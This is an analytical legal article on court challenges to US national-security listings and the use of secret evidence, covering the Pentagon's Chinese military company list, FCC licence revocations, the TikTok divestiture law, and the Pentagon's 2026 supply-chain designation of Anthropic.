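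The memo also misquoted the law. Section 1237 covered companies that the Chinese military or a ministry owned or controlled, or that were "affiliated with" either. It covered companies with ties to the defence industry only if an entity affiliated with that industry owned or controlled them. The memo left out that condition, which made the test much easier to meet. Contreras rejected the department's view that "affiliated with" could mean "closely associated with". He read the phrase as requiring effective control, or common ownership or control, and Xiaomi's founders controlled Xiaomi.

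Luokung, which makes mapping and navigation software, won a similar ruling two months later. The department had first listed it under a misspelled name. Contreras (2021), in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, went through the five grounds in a three-page memo:

- joint work on commercial space technology with another Chinese company;
- its use of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems;
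- a cooperation agreement with a state mapping centre;
- a partnership with a state-owned company on "smart city" services;
- a subsidiary's cooperation with Huawei, which was already on the list.

All of this evidence seemed to come from news articles or Luokung's own website. Contreras thought it showed, at most, that Luokung sold, or hoped to sell, to bodies with ties to the Chinese state, as Apple does. The government's lawyer conceded that if the judge kept his definition of "affiliated with", "the game is over for the government".

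In both cases the government's lawyers said they had no plans to rely on further evidence, and in Luokung's they said this included classified evidence. The rulings were preliminary, so Contreras decided only that the companies would probably win. The government agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list in May 2021. Luokung dropped its suit in June, after a new executive order let Americans buy its shares again, according to Law360's *Luokung Technology Corp. et al v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* (2021).

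### A wider definition

By then Congress had passed a second listing law, section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021. It added a category of "military-civil fusion contributor", which includes companies that knowingly receive Chinese government assistance through science and technology programmes started by China's military planners. In December 2024 Congress widened the law. A company now qualifies if it is "affiliated with" any of several Chinese state or military bodies, which the statute defines as being "in close formal or informal association". This definition is very close to the reading that Contreras had rejected.

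The 2024 amendments also require the Defense Department to publish a justification for each company it lists, and let it submit classified evidence to a reviewing court ex parte and in camera. The penalties differ from those of 2021. Listed companies can't contract with the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security, and they lose access to some Energy Department funding. Godoy and Freifeld (2026), in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*, report that a ban on buying their products through third parties takes effect in 2027. The list had grown to 188 companies by June 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

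The department did better in court under section 1260H, at least at first. In 2025 a trial judge in Washington upheld its listings of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and DJI, the world's largest drone maker. The wider definition explains much of this, and the department had also begun replacing its short memos of 2021 with reports that cited sources for its findings. The standard of deference had barely changed, since Contreras had also promised the department "heightened deference" when he ruled against it.

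Both companies appealed. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit reversed the Hesai ruling and part of the DJI ruling, on quite different grounds.

### DJI and the blacked-out explanation

While DJI was challenging an earlier listing, the department listed it again and gave the company a partly redacted report explaining why. Officials had found that DJI received assistance from the Chinese state and that it contributed to China's defence industry. Both sides agreed that the law required both findings for a listing.

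The evidence of state assistance in the readable pages was that China's main economic planning agency, which has links to the military, had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center". A news article described the tax breaks and cash subsidies that such centres enjoy. DJI objected that this showed only that it was eligible for these benefits. Writing for the D.C. Circuit in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) thought it reasonable to infer that DJI was receiving them.

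This evidence isn't obviously stronger than the evidence against Xiaomi. The article counted 1,636 such centres, and DJI claimed that Volkswagen and Nissan had the same status. But the legal question had changed. An award to Lei Jun was almost no evidence of who controlled Xiaomi, whereas a government subsidy is itself a form of the assistance that section 1260H covers.

The department had more trouble with the other finding, because it had redacted every word under the heading "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base". The trial judge decided he didn't need to read the secret version. He upheld the finding using arguments from the government's lawyers and information from other parts of the report.

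The appeals judges held that the trial judge could not do this. Under the *Chenery* principle, a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency had when it made the decision. The hidden explanation might have had nothing to do with the facts the department's lawyers were now citing. The department urged the appeals judges to read the classified pages, but they chose to send the case back to the trial judge, who may now read those pages and decide whether they support the finding. He may also consider whether DJI or its lawyers should get some form of access, which *Ralls* did not require and the appeals court did not promise.

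### What Hesai should have seen

The department first listed Hesai in January 2024. After the company sued, officials withdrew the listing in October and immediately issued a new one with several additional grounds and more evidence. Hesai saw the material only after the decision was final. The trial judge thought that any procedural mistake was harmless, because Hesai hadn't shown that a reply would have made a difference.

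In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the court disagreed and extended the *Ralls* rule to the list. The department must therefore disclose its unclassified evidence and let a company respond before it makes a listing final. As in the terrorist-listing cases behind that rule, the court refused to treat the lack of a chance to respond as harmless.

The department had argued that advance notice would let companies hide their ties to foreign governments, for instance by spinning off assets. The judges accepted that a specific danger could justify giving notice only after the listing. But they could not see why Hesai, a publicly traded company already on the list, would start hiding things if it heard that the department might list it again.

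DJI had also made a due process claim and lost it four days earlier, in an opinion by the same judge. Both companies had the same label, and the difference came from the arguments their lawyers made. To trigger due process in these cases, a company must show damage to its reputation and either that the government took away a legal right or that the stigma largely shuts it out of its trade. Hesai pointed out that a listed company loses the right to compete for certain federal contracts, and the court agreed that this was a legal right. DJI's lawyers argued on appeal only that the stigma had shut it out of its trade. That argument had almost no chance of succeeding, because DJI had 90 per cent of the world's consumer drone market by one estimate the court cited.

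Hesai has gained little in practice so far. The judges left its listing in place while the department reconsiders it, and officials had already put the company on the new list in June 2026.

### The fund that owned 5.32 per cent

WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does laboratory work and manufacturing for drug makers, had much more contact with the department. It briefed officials in August 2024 and stayed off the next list. It met them again in November 2025, unaware that the deputy secretary of defense had told Congress in October that the company belonged on the list. In February 2026 a version of the list naming WuXi appeared online for about an hour. The only justification was one sentence alleging that one Chinese state body indirectly owned WuXi and that WuXi was indirectly affiliated with another state body and with the army. On June 8 WuXi wrote to dispute each claim, and hours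 later the department listed it, using the same sentence as justification.

WuXi AppTec first saw the internal report behind that sentence after it sued. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), compared the report with its sources and blocked the listing on August 7. Officials had written that a state aerospace group held 5.32 per cent of WuXi through an investment fund, but according to the web pages they cited, WuXi shares made up 5.32 per cent of the fund. By WuXi's calculation, the fund had owned about 0.001 per cent of the company.

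The claims about affiliation were based on a Chinese government table of approved drug studies. Officials said that WuXi had obtained approval for studies and conducted them in partnership with universities and a military hospital. But the table listed WuXi or its subsidiaries only as an outside laboratory. For one study, it listed the University of Michigan as the applicant, a role much more closely tied to the approval than that of an outside laboratory. Chief Judge James Boasberg observed that, by the department's logic, the university would count as a Chinese military company.

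Boasberg applied the broad 2024 definition and a standard of review he described as "extremely deferential", but still ruled against the department because it had misread its own evidence. He left the department free to list WuXi again if it described the sources accurately and explained why they met the legal test.

The department had identified no classified intelligence, so WuXi could check all the evidence. A careful judge might have caught the ownership mistake without WuXi's help, but would have found it harder to work out how drug studies are organised. WuXi could explain that the drug maker hires the laboratory and the hospital separately. If officials had shown WuXi the unclassified evidence in the spring, as *Hesai* now requires, a short letter could have corrected both errors before customers began to leave. Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's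 Owner* (2026) reports that the department removed WuXi from the list in November but reserved the right to relist it on other grounds.

Alibaba, which was added to the list in June 2026, is also suing, and says there is no evidence that it has links to China's military. So far it has won on a side issue. ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026) reports that a court ruled in October that the government can't deny Pentagon contracts to companies just because their lobbying firms also represent Alibaba.

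### Licences revoked on paper

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has been more successful in court. Under section 214 of the Communications Act, carriers need its permission to run phone and data lines in the United States. In 2021 it revoked the permission of China Telecom (Americas), the American arm of a Chinese state-owned carrier. In 2022 it did the same to Pacific Networks and its subsidiary ComNet, which the Chinese state also ultimately owns.

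The FCC gave similar reasons in both cases. It said the Chinese government could pressure the companies to help it spy on or disrupt American communications. It also found that the companies had broken earlier promises to American security agencies and had not been candid with officials, so it didn't trust them to keep new promises.

Other parts of the government had urged the FCC to act against China Telecom and had supplied both classified and unclassified evidence. The FCC concluded that the unclassified evidence was enough on its own. The D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation on that basis in December 2022, so it didn't have to decide whether the classified evidence was sound or whether China Telecom should have seen some of it.

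China Telecom wanted a hearing with live witnesses it could question, but the FCC handled the case in writing. It ordered the company to explain why it should keep its licence, and revoked the licence about eighteen months later, after further submissions. The court held that nothing in the statute, the FCC's rules and past practice, or due process entitled the company to a fuller hearing. It rejected much the same request from Pacific Networks in August 2023.

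These rulings seem right on their facts. Nobody disputed who owned the companies, and the parties argued mostly about what followed from that. Cross-examination helps to show whether a witness is lying or mistaken, but it adds little when the two sides draw different conclusions from the same documents. Unlike Xiaomi and Hesai, the companies had also had a chance to answer the government's main points before it acted.

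### When secret evidence makes a difference

| Case | Law | Classified evidence | Basis of the ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi (2021) | Section 1237 | None offered | Two-page memo | Listing blocked |
| Luokung (2021) | Section 1237 | None offered | Three-page memo | Listing blocked |
| China Telecom (2022) | Communications Act | Given to the FCC | Unclassified evidence | FCC won |
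| Pacific Networks (2023) | Communications Act | No part in the court's reasoning | Unclassified evidence | FCC won |
| WuXi (2026) | Section 1260H | None identified | Internal report and its public sources | Listing blocked |
| DJI (2026) | Section 1260H | All of one finding, part of another | Unclassified version of the report | Partly reversed; still listed |
| Hesai (2026) | Section 1260H | Not at issue | Lack of notice before listing | New process ordered; still listed |

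Agencies have tended to win when their unclassified evidence was enough on its own to support the decision, and to lose when it was weak. Judges have good reasons to prefer cases they can decide on unclassified evidence, because they can publish their full reasoning and do not have to decide how much of a secret file the company may see.

Secret evidence may still be important. An agency with a strong public case can leave out classified material, as the FCC did. Officials whose case depends on intelligence may prefer to act through CFIUS and the president, whose findings no court reviews, or may not act at all. The seven lawsuits can't be used to measure how often officials make either choice.

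*Hesai* is a partial exception, because the department lost on appeal even though the trial judge had found the evidence adequate. The appeals court ruled only that the company should have seen the evidence sooner, and didn't assess the evidence itself.

Secret evidence can also help the government before anyone has weighed it. Boasberg discussed a 2021 case in which another judge refused to suspend State Department sanctions against Strait Shipbrokers, partly because the file might be dense and classified and officials were still declassifying parts of it. For many companies, this early stage matters most. WuXi's customers began cancelling work within weeks, and many would not have returned even if the company had won two years later.

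DJI's case is the hardest to reconcile with the pattern, because the department gave no public reasons for one of the two necessary findings. The appeals court could have struck down the listing for that, but instead it told the trial judge that he couldn't use public facts to supply the missing reasons, and left him free to read the classified explanation. If he finds that explanation convincing, DJI could stay on the list because of a passage of which it has seen only the heading.

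## The TikTok divestiture law

DJI could challenge its listing because the Defense Department had withheld its reasons for a finding that the law required, but Congress does not have to give a company reasons for passing a law against it. In April 2024 it passed a law requiring ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to sell the app's American business or lose access to the American market. Members of Congress had received classified briefings before they voted, and the government later gave the courts classified evidence to defend the law. The judges upheld the law without using that evidence, and the government then declined to enforce it for a year.

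### What the Act forbids

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act restricts ByteDance indirectly. It bars other companies from offering TikTok to Americans through an app store or hosting it on their servers, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024). Violators face penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so neither Apple nor Google could afford to ignore the Act.

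The Act names ByteDance and TikTok and covers every app they operate, including the video editor CapCut. The ban on these apps was due to start on January 19, 2025, 270 days after President Biden signed the Act. The president could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale was making progress.

ByteDance could prevent the ban, or lift it later, through a "qualified divestiture". This meant a sale that, in the president's judgment, ended Chinese control of the app and left no operational relationship between the American business and ByteDance. The Act specifically rules out any agreement to share data and any cooperation on the algorithm that chooses which videos people see. It treats a company as foreign-controlled if people or firms based in an adversary country own at least 20 per cent of it.

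The Act has a separate route for other apps. The president can designate a social app with more than a million monthly users if someone in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea controls it and it poses a significant threat. He must first publish a notice and, at least 30 days before the designation, send Congress a public report describing the specific danger, with a classified annex. The company would then at least have a published statement of the case against it. The Act guaranteed ByteDance no such statement, though a House committee published a report on the bill, and ByteDance had been arguing with officials about the same concerns for years.

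### The 2020 order and the failed talks

ByteDance relaunched TikTok in the United States in 2018 after buying another video app, Musical.ly. CFIUS questioned it about that purchase in 2019, and in August 2020 concluded that TikTok could not reduce the risks enough. President Trump then ordered ByteDance to sell. In a separate order, he used emergency economic powers to prohibit certain dealings with the company, but two federal courts blocked those prohibitions because he had exceeded his powers.

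ByteDance challenged the order to sell, and in February 2021 the D.C. Circuit put the case on hold so the two sides could negotiate. TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls, nine written presentations and 15 email exchanges. It made its final offer in August 2022. Under that offer, a new subsidiary with government-approved managers would look after Americans' data. Oracle, an American software company, would inspect the source code. The government could order TikTok to shut down in certain circumstances.

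Officials rejected ByteDance's proposed security agreement because some American data would still have reached China and ByteDance would still have had a say in running the app. They also doubted they could detect violations, and didn't trust ByteDance to comply.

Steven Weber, an expert witness for TikTok, criticised this reasoning in a declaration reprinted in the Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024). He objected that officials were asking for a "perfect review" of the code, which no software company could offer. He also pointed out that outside monitors exist because the parties don't trust each other, and that the government accepts monitors even for Chinese firms that have committed national-security crimes. This is a fair point, but monitoring a company's shipments is probably easier than monitoring a constantly changing recommendation algorithm.

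TikTok was much better informed than Ralls had been. It knew roughly what officials were concerned about and had two years to respond.

### Secret briefings in Congress

After rejecting TikTok's offer, the Biden administration sought a new law. On March 7, 2024, intelligence and law enforcement officials gave the House Energy and Commerce Committee a classified briefing. The committee approved the bill 50–0 that day, about 48 hours after its introduction, according to Roll Call's *House panel votes for TikTok divestiture, curtailed data brokering* (2024). In *Here's the transcript of the secret briefing that kicked off the TikTok law*, Phillips credited that vote with giving the bill its momentum. Meanwhile, TikTok had sent users an alert telling them to call Congress, and so many did that some offices shut off their phones.

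On March 12, officials from the FBI, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence briefed House members, as Siegel, Scott and colleagues (2024) reported in *How a possible TikTok ban could play out in Congress*. The House passed the bill the next day, 352 to 65. The Congressional Record's *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024) shows that leaders used a fast-track procedure, which limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority.

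Some members left the briefings unpersuaded. Fortune (2024) quoted Representative Robert Garcia, who said his opinion had "not changed at all", and Representative Sara Jacobs, who said she had heard nothing "unique to TikTok". Jacobs voted against the bill. In her office's statement, *Rep. Sara Jacobs Votes Against TikTok Ban* (2024), she said she had reviewed the intelligence and took Chinese influence operations seriously, but she thought a ban was a "blunt instrument" that would leave American data brokers free to sell people's information.

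The Senate's Commerce and Intelligence committees also scheduled a classified briefing, according to Punchbowl News' *Senate schedules TikTok briefing*. On April 23 the Senate approved the measure 79–18. By then it was part of a large spending package that included aid to Ukraine and Israel, so this vote is weaker evidence than the House vote of members' views on TikTok. Congress had also extended the sale deadline from about six months in the committee's bill to 270 days.

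### The blacked-out brief

The Act sends constitutional challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, so no trial court examined the facts first. ByteDance and TikTok sued, as did eight people who post on the app and a group called BASED Politics. The government defended the law mainly with three sworn declarations, from Casey Blackburn of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, Kevin Vorndran of the FBI and David Newman of the Justice Department. It redacted parts of all three. The companies estimated that the government wanted to keep more than 15 per cent of its brief and 30 per cent of its evidence secret, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

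Berman and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The TikTok Case Will Be Determined by What's Behind the Government's Black Lines*, found that the government had redacted nearly half of its central argument, the section on national security, sometimes blacking out pages at a time. Readers often couldn't tell even what a hidden passage was meant to prove. An unclassified summary could have helped, perhaps by stating that the next two pages concerned data transfers or a particular Chinese agency.

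The government wanted only the judges to read the classified parts of its evidence. It told them that this material gave extra context and grounding that had helped Congress and the executive branch, according to Michigan Public's *Court to decide who can see secret evidence U.S. has filed against TikTok* (2024). In July, the House committee had also voted to give the Justice Department a transcript of its closed March hearing, PYMNTS reported in *House Committee Votes to Aid Defense of TikTok Ban*. Redacted excerpts from the transcript later became part of the court record.

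TikTok objected that the classified material was not in the formal record of the law's passage. Berman and Rozenshtein found this unconvincing, because members had heard classified briefings whether or not Congress wrote them down. TikTok's better objection was that it had found mistakes in the parts of the government's brief it could read. Nobody on TikTok's side could check the secret pages for similar errors. The government had cited a *Forbes* article as evidence that employees in China had abused a tool for "heating" videos, or manually boosting their audience. Weber checked the article and found that it did not place those employees in China. They had boosted their own accounts and those of people they knew, which broke company rules but had no obvious connection to Chinese policy.

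TikTok asked the court to reject the secret filings or, failing that, to appoint a special master, probably a trial judge, to examine the classified files and recommend ways to limit the unfairness. It also asked the court to suspend the law during that review. Berman and Rozenshtein expected the government to win in the end, but thought the delay might be worthwhile. A judgment that rested on hidden facts would be hard for the public to trust and hard for later courts to apply to the next foreign-owned app.

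### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The three judges upheld the law on December 6, 2024. They let the government file its classified material but relied only on the public filings, and they denied the request for a special master as moot.

The judges assumed that the law had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest First Amendment test. It requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason and that no alternative that restricts speech less would work as well. The judges accepted two reasons and thought either was enough. One was that China could obtain data about tens of millions of Americans through TikTok. The other was that it could secretly manipulate what they watched.

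The public evidence for the concern about data was fairly strong. Chinese hackers had taken financial records on 147 million Americans from a credit-reporting agency and "reams" of personal data from the government's personnel office. Chinese laws require companies to cooperate with the security services. TikTok's privacy policy described extensive data collection, and its witnesses acknowledged that some protected data would still have reached ByteDance under the 2022 offer.

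The evidence on manipulation was thinner. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. TikTok's *Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024) described this more broadly, as an admission that China had never been shown to misuse either the data or the content. The court answered that officials knew of censorship outside China at Beijing's request, and that TikTok had never squarely denied manipulating content on Chinese orders. It added that the lack of evidence in the United States might only reflect how little the government could see. That may well be true, but no company could rebut it, since the government can give the same explanation whenever it finds nothing.

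Most of TikTok's detailed replies, including Weber's corrections to the government's evidence, made no difference to the outcome. The judges treated the arguments over anonymised data and Oracle's code review as disputes about judgments that were the government's to make, and said they would have reached the same result even if TikTok had won every factual dispute.

TikTok also argued that Congress should have explained the law in formal findings because it had singled out one company. The judges said that Congress doesn't have to make the kind of record an agency makes for a reviewing court. They also didn't consider the Act an unconstitutional legislative punishment, because it required a sale rather than a confiscation and ByteDance could return to the market at any time by selling.

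Chief Judge Srinivasan agreed with the result but thought the court should have applied a less strict test. He pointed out that Congress had restricted foreign control of radio since 1912, so the TikTok law continued an old practice. A week later the D.C. Circuit (2024) refused to suspend the law while TikTok appealed to the Supreme Court.

### The Supreme Court, step by step

The Supreme Court heard *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on January 10, 2025, and unanimously upheld the law on January 17, two days before the deadline. The main opinion is unsigned and rests on narrower grounds than the lower court's.

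The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applies. The Act regulates who owns a company, and the Court had never treated such a rule as a direct regulation of speech. But nobody disputed that ByteDance could not realistically sell TikTok within 270 days, and the resulting effective ban would plainly affect what 170 million people could say and watch.

The Court next had to decide how strict a test to use, which depended on whether the law targeted the content of speech. It held that the law did not. The Act doesn't mention any topic or opinion, and TikTok could not have escaped it by showing different videos. Keeping personal data away from China is also a goal unrelated to the videos' content. The law singled out one speaker, which often makes courts suspicious, but the justices thought TikTok's size and its exposure to Chinese control justified the special treatment.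 They stressed that a law aimed at anyone else would need its own analysis.

The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. The government had to show that the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. TikTok didn't seriously dispute the interest or the amount of data it collected. It argued that China was unlikely to use TikTok for spying because it had better ways to get the same information.

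The Court answered that judges "must accord substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress". As in *Holder*, incomplete evidence could be enough. The government had to draw a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, but it did not have to show that China had already taken TikTok's data. China's long effort to collect data on Americans supported such an inference. The government could also choose a more drastic remedy than alternatives such as disclosure rules or the 2022 offer, so long as the remedy was not substantially broader than the problem required.

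The Court avoided ruling on the remaining concern, manipulated content, which TikTok said had tainted the whole law. It concluded that Congress would have passed the same law because of TikTok's data collection alone, and remarked that no legislator seemed to have disputed the risks of that collection. Garcia's and Jacobs's comments after the briefing are somewhat at odds with that remark, though they made them to reporters and not in a debate.

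In a footnote, the Court wrote that its analysis was "based on the public record, without reference to the classified evidence". The justices could have looked at the classified material, since the docket in SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland* records that sealed files from the lower court arrived on January 3. They chose a ground that the public evidence could support and dropped the one for which classified evidence would probably have mattered most.

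Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had declined to consider the classified evidence. He thought secret evidence raised "obvious constitutional concerns", because a party usually has the right to see the evidence and show that it is untrue. He left open whether some procedure could give a company a similar opportunity when evidence is classified, and suggested that Congress or the committee that writes court rules might consider the question. Gorsuch also rejected the government's argument about covert manipulation, since the same conduct could be described as "editorial discretion", and he doubted that the law was content-neutral. He still voted to uphold it because he found the data risk real, but he called his views tentative because the Court had had only two weeks to decide the case.

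Justice Sotomayor disagreed on a different point. She saw no reason for the Court to assume without deciding that the First Amendment applied, because earlier cases left no doubt that it did. In her view, TikTok engages in expressive activity when it compiles and curates videos, and the people who post there have a right to associate with the publisher they prefer. She joined the rest of the opinion, including the footnote on classified evidence.

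### Whether the secret evidence mattered

One encouraging reading of the case is that if a public record is enough to force the sale of an app that half the country used, officials elsewhere should have to explain why they need secrecy. The government won unanimously with evidence that anyone could read. The data argument in particular rested on TikTok's own documents, Chinese statutes and well-known hacks, and TikTok was able to answer all of it.

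On the other reading, secret briefings persuaded Congress to act, and no court later checked what officials said in them. The committee voted unanimously within hours of its briefing, and the government told the D.C. Circuit that classified information had helped Congress. A mistake in the briefing could have led to the law without coming up in the lawsuit.

The briefings probably affected how fast the bill moved more than whether it passed. Two presidents had already called TikTok a risk, Congress had banned the app from government devices in 2022, and the House report listed several pages of public warnings, so some bill might have passed without classified evidence. But a 50–0 vote two days after a bill's introduction is unusual, and it is hard to believe that the briefing contributed nothing, though nobody can say how many votes it changed.

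The courts relied on the public record, but parts of that record were conclusions that officials had sworn to, with the supporting details redacted. A court that defers to such a conclusion relies on people who have read the secret evidence, though not directly on the evidence itself. The Supreme Court's narrower ruling depended less on such deference than the D.C. Circuit's did, because TikTok hardly contested the facts about data. An agency with a weaker public case could not expect the same result, particularly if courts gave it less deference than they give Congress.

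### A year without enforcement

TikTok stopped working for Americans late on January 18, 2025. It came back the next day, after Trump, who was about to return to office, promised that companies would not face penalties. He had changed his mind about TikTok since 2020, and had filed a brief asking the Supreme Court to delay the deadline so that he could negotiate. On January 20 he told the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days.

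Trump signed four more such orders that year, in April, June and twice in September. The orders directed the government not to enforce the law, rather than using the one extension the Act allowed, which was limited to 90 days and required a certification to Congress. Apple and Google put the app back in their stores in February after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them that they would not be liable. The last order moved the date to January 23, 2026 (Caixin Global, 2026), and declared that a planned joint venture would count as a qualified divestiture.

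ByteDance signed the deal in December 2025, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), and closed it on January 22, 2026. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each own 15 per cent of the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture. The smaller investors include the investment firm of Dell Technologies founder Michael Dell, according to an announcement on Silver Lake's site. ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent, as SiliconANGLE reported in *That was a long wait, but TikTok US is finally a done deal* (2026), just below the Act's 20 per cent threshold.

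The deal may not be the full separation from ByteDance that Congress asked for. Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Seals Deal to Operate in the US After Years of Drama* (2026) describes a transfer of only "parts" of the American operations. MLex's *TikTok sets up USDS joint venture under Trump executive order* (2026) reports that companies ByteDance owns will still handle some commercial functions and make the American app work with the global one. That seems like an operational relationship, although the Act leaves the decision to the president.

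The security arrangements also resemble the offer that officials rejected in 2022. Oracle is again the security partner, and a separate American entity again guards the data. The main difference is ownership. Outside investors now hold 80.1 per cent, and a seven-member board oversees the business. The Biden administration had said ownership was the main problem, so ByteDance has made a real concession. Biden officials had also said that they could not adequately monitor the code or the flow of data, and the public announcements don't explain how the new company has solved that.

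### Public support

Surveys by the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether the government should ban TikTok.

| Survey | Support a ban | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50% | 22% | 28% |
| Autumn 2023 | 38% | 27% | 35% |
| Summer 2024 | 32% | 28% | 39% |
| Early 2025 | 34% | 32% | 33% |

Most of the fall in public support for a ban came before Congress acted, so neither the classified briefings nor the later delays can have caused it. The survey question was also about a ban, and some people who opposed one may have been happy with a sale. Still, four-fifths of the House voted for the bill after hearing from intelligence officials, while support among the public, who had heard only the open case, was at about a third and did not recover. A unanimous Supreme Court ruling made little difference. A fuller public explanation might have reached the many people who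 were undecided throughout.

### What the delay did to the claim of urgency

The government insisted in court on the January 2025 deadline, and the judges worked to that schedule. The D.C. Circuit refused to pause the law even briefly, and the Supreme Court decided a major free speech case in two weeks. The executive branch then did not enforce the law for about a year, longer than the 270 days Congress had originally allowed for a sale.

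Trump's delay in enforcing the law doesn't prove that the danger was imaginary. Officials had described a slow risk, in which a foreign government might collect data for years and use it later, and had never claimed that harm was imminent. A president could reasonably accept another year of that risk in exchange for a negotiated sale, and the threat of a ban probably helped persuade ByteDance to negotiate. But Trump didn't publish an assessment showing that the risk had fallen or had always been tolerable. He had access to the classified evidence, and the public could not tell whether he had found it weak or had decided that banning a popular app would do him too much political harm.

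The delay most undermines the argument that there was no time for a better procedure. A special master would have needed months, which seemed impossible in the autumn of 2024. In fact, a security-cleared judge would have had more than a year to review the classified declarations, give TikTok a summary and report on whether the evidence held up. The next time the government asks a court to hurry because of secret evidence, the company's lawyers will cite the TikTok delay.

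## The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after a dispute over the terms of a contract for the company's AI model, Claude. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, called the designation unprecedented. In the TikTok case, the government kept part of its evidence secret and won on the rest. Its evidence for the Anthropic designation ended up on a public court docket, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about it.

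### The two prohibited uses

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the largely undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and fires without a human decision.

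In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

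By early 2026 both sides were arguing in public. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act (which also contains the CFIUS law) to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Treating Claude as too dangerous for the military to use is hard to reconcile with forcing Anthropic to supply it because the military needs it.

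Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and giving some of them six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to make the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would still have to serve the department for up to six months.

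Michael's risk analysis came afterwards and is dated Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received the official letters on March 4. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes

Hegseth sent two letters because he was acting under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code dates from 2010, when Congress worried that foreign suppliers could slip malicious code into military systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, which other agencies can also use, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

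| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to reduce the risk, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
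| Notice to the company first | Not required by the statute | Required, with a chance to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
| Secrecy | The department may limit disclosure in some circumstances | The government may show classified evidence to the judges alone |
| Where to sue | Federal trial court | D.C. Circuit |

The main safeguards in section 3252 are inside the government. The secretary must consult procurement officials, put the findings in writing, and tell congressional committees which milder measures the department considered and why they would not work. Department regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

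Section 4713 entitles the company to notice and a chance to respond. An agency head can delay notice only after determining that an urgent national-security interest requires immediate action. The agency must then provide both "as soon as practicable" once it has dealt with the emergency.

Anthropic explained in its petition to the D.C. Circuit that the court could directly review only the section 4713 decision. Anthropic therefore also sued in California the same day, March 9, to challenge the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

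### The four-page memo

Lin temporarily blocked all three measures on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government's entire rationale was in Michael's four-page memo, which he had written after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions.

Michael mainly argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of hidden biases and "backdoors", or secret ways into a system. Anthropic answered in sworn statements that once it has delivered a model to the military, it can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. It said the model doesn't change on its own, and that an update means replacing it with a newly trained model, which the department and its cloud providers test first.

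The government offered no evidence against this. On March 17 Michael had sworn that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. He did not repeat the claim in his next declaration, a week later. By the summer the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that the department decides whether to install any future version. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found anything malicious.

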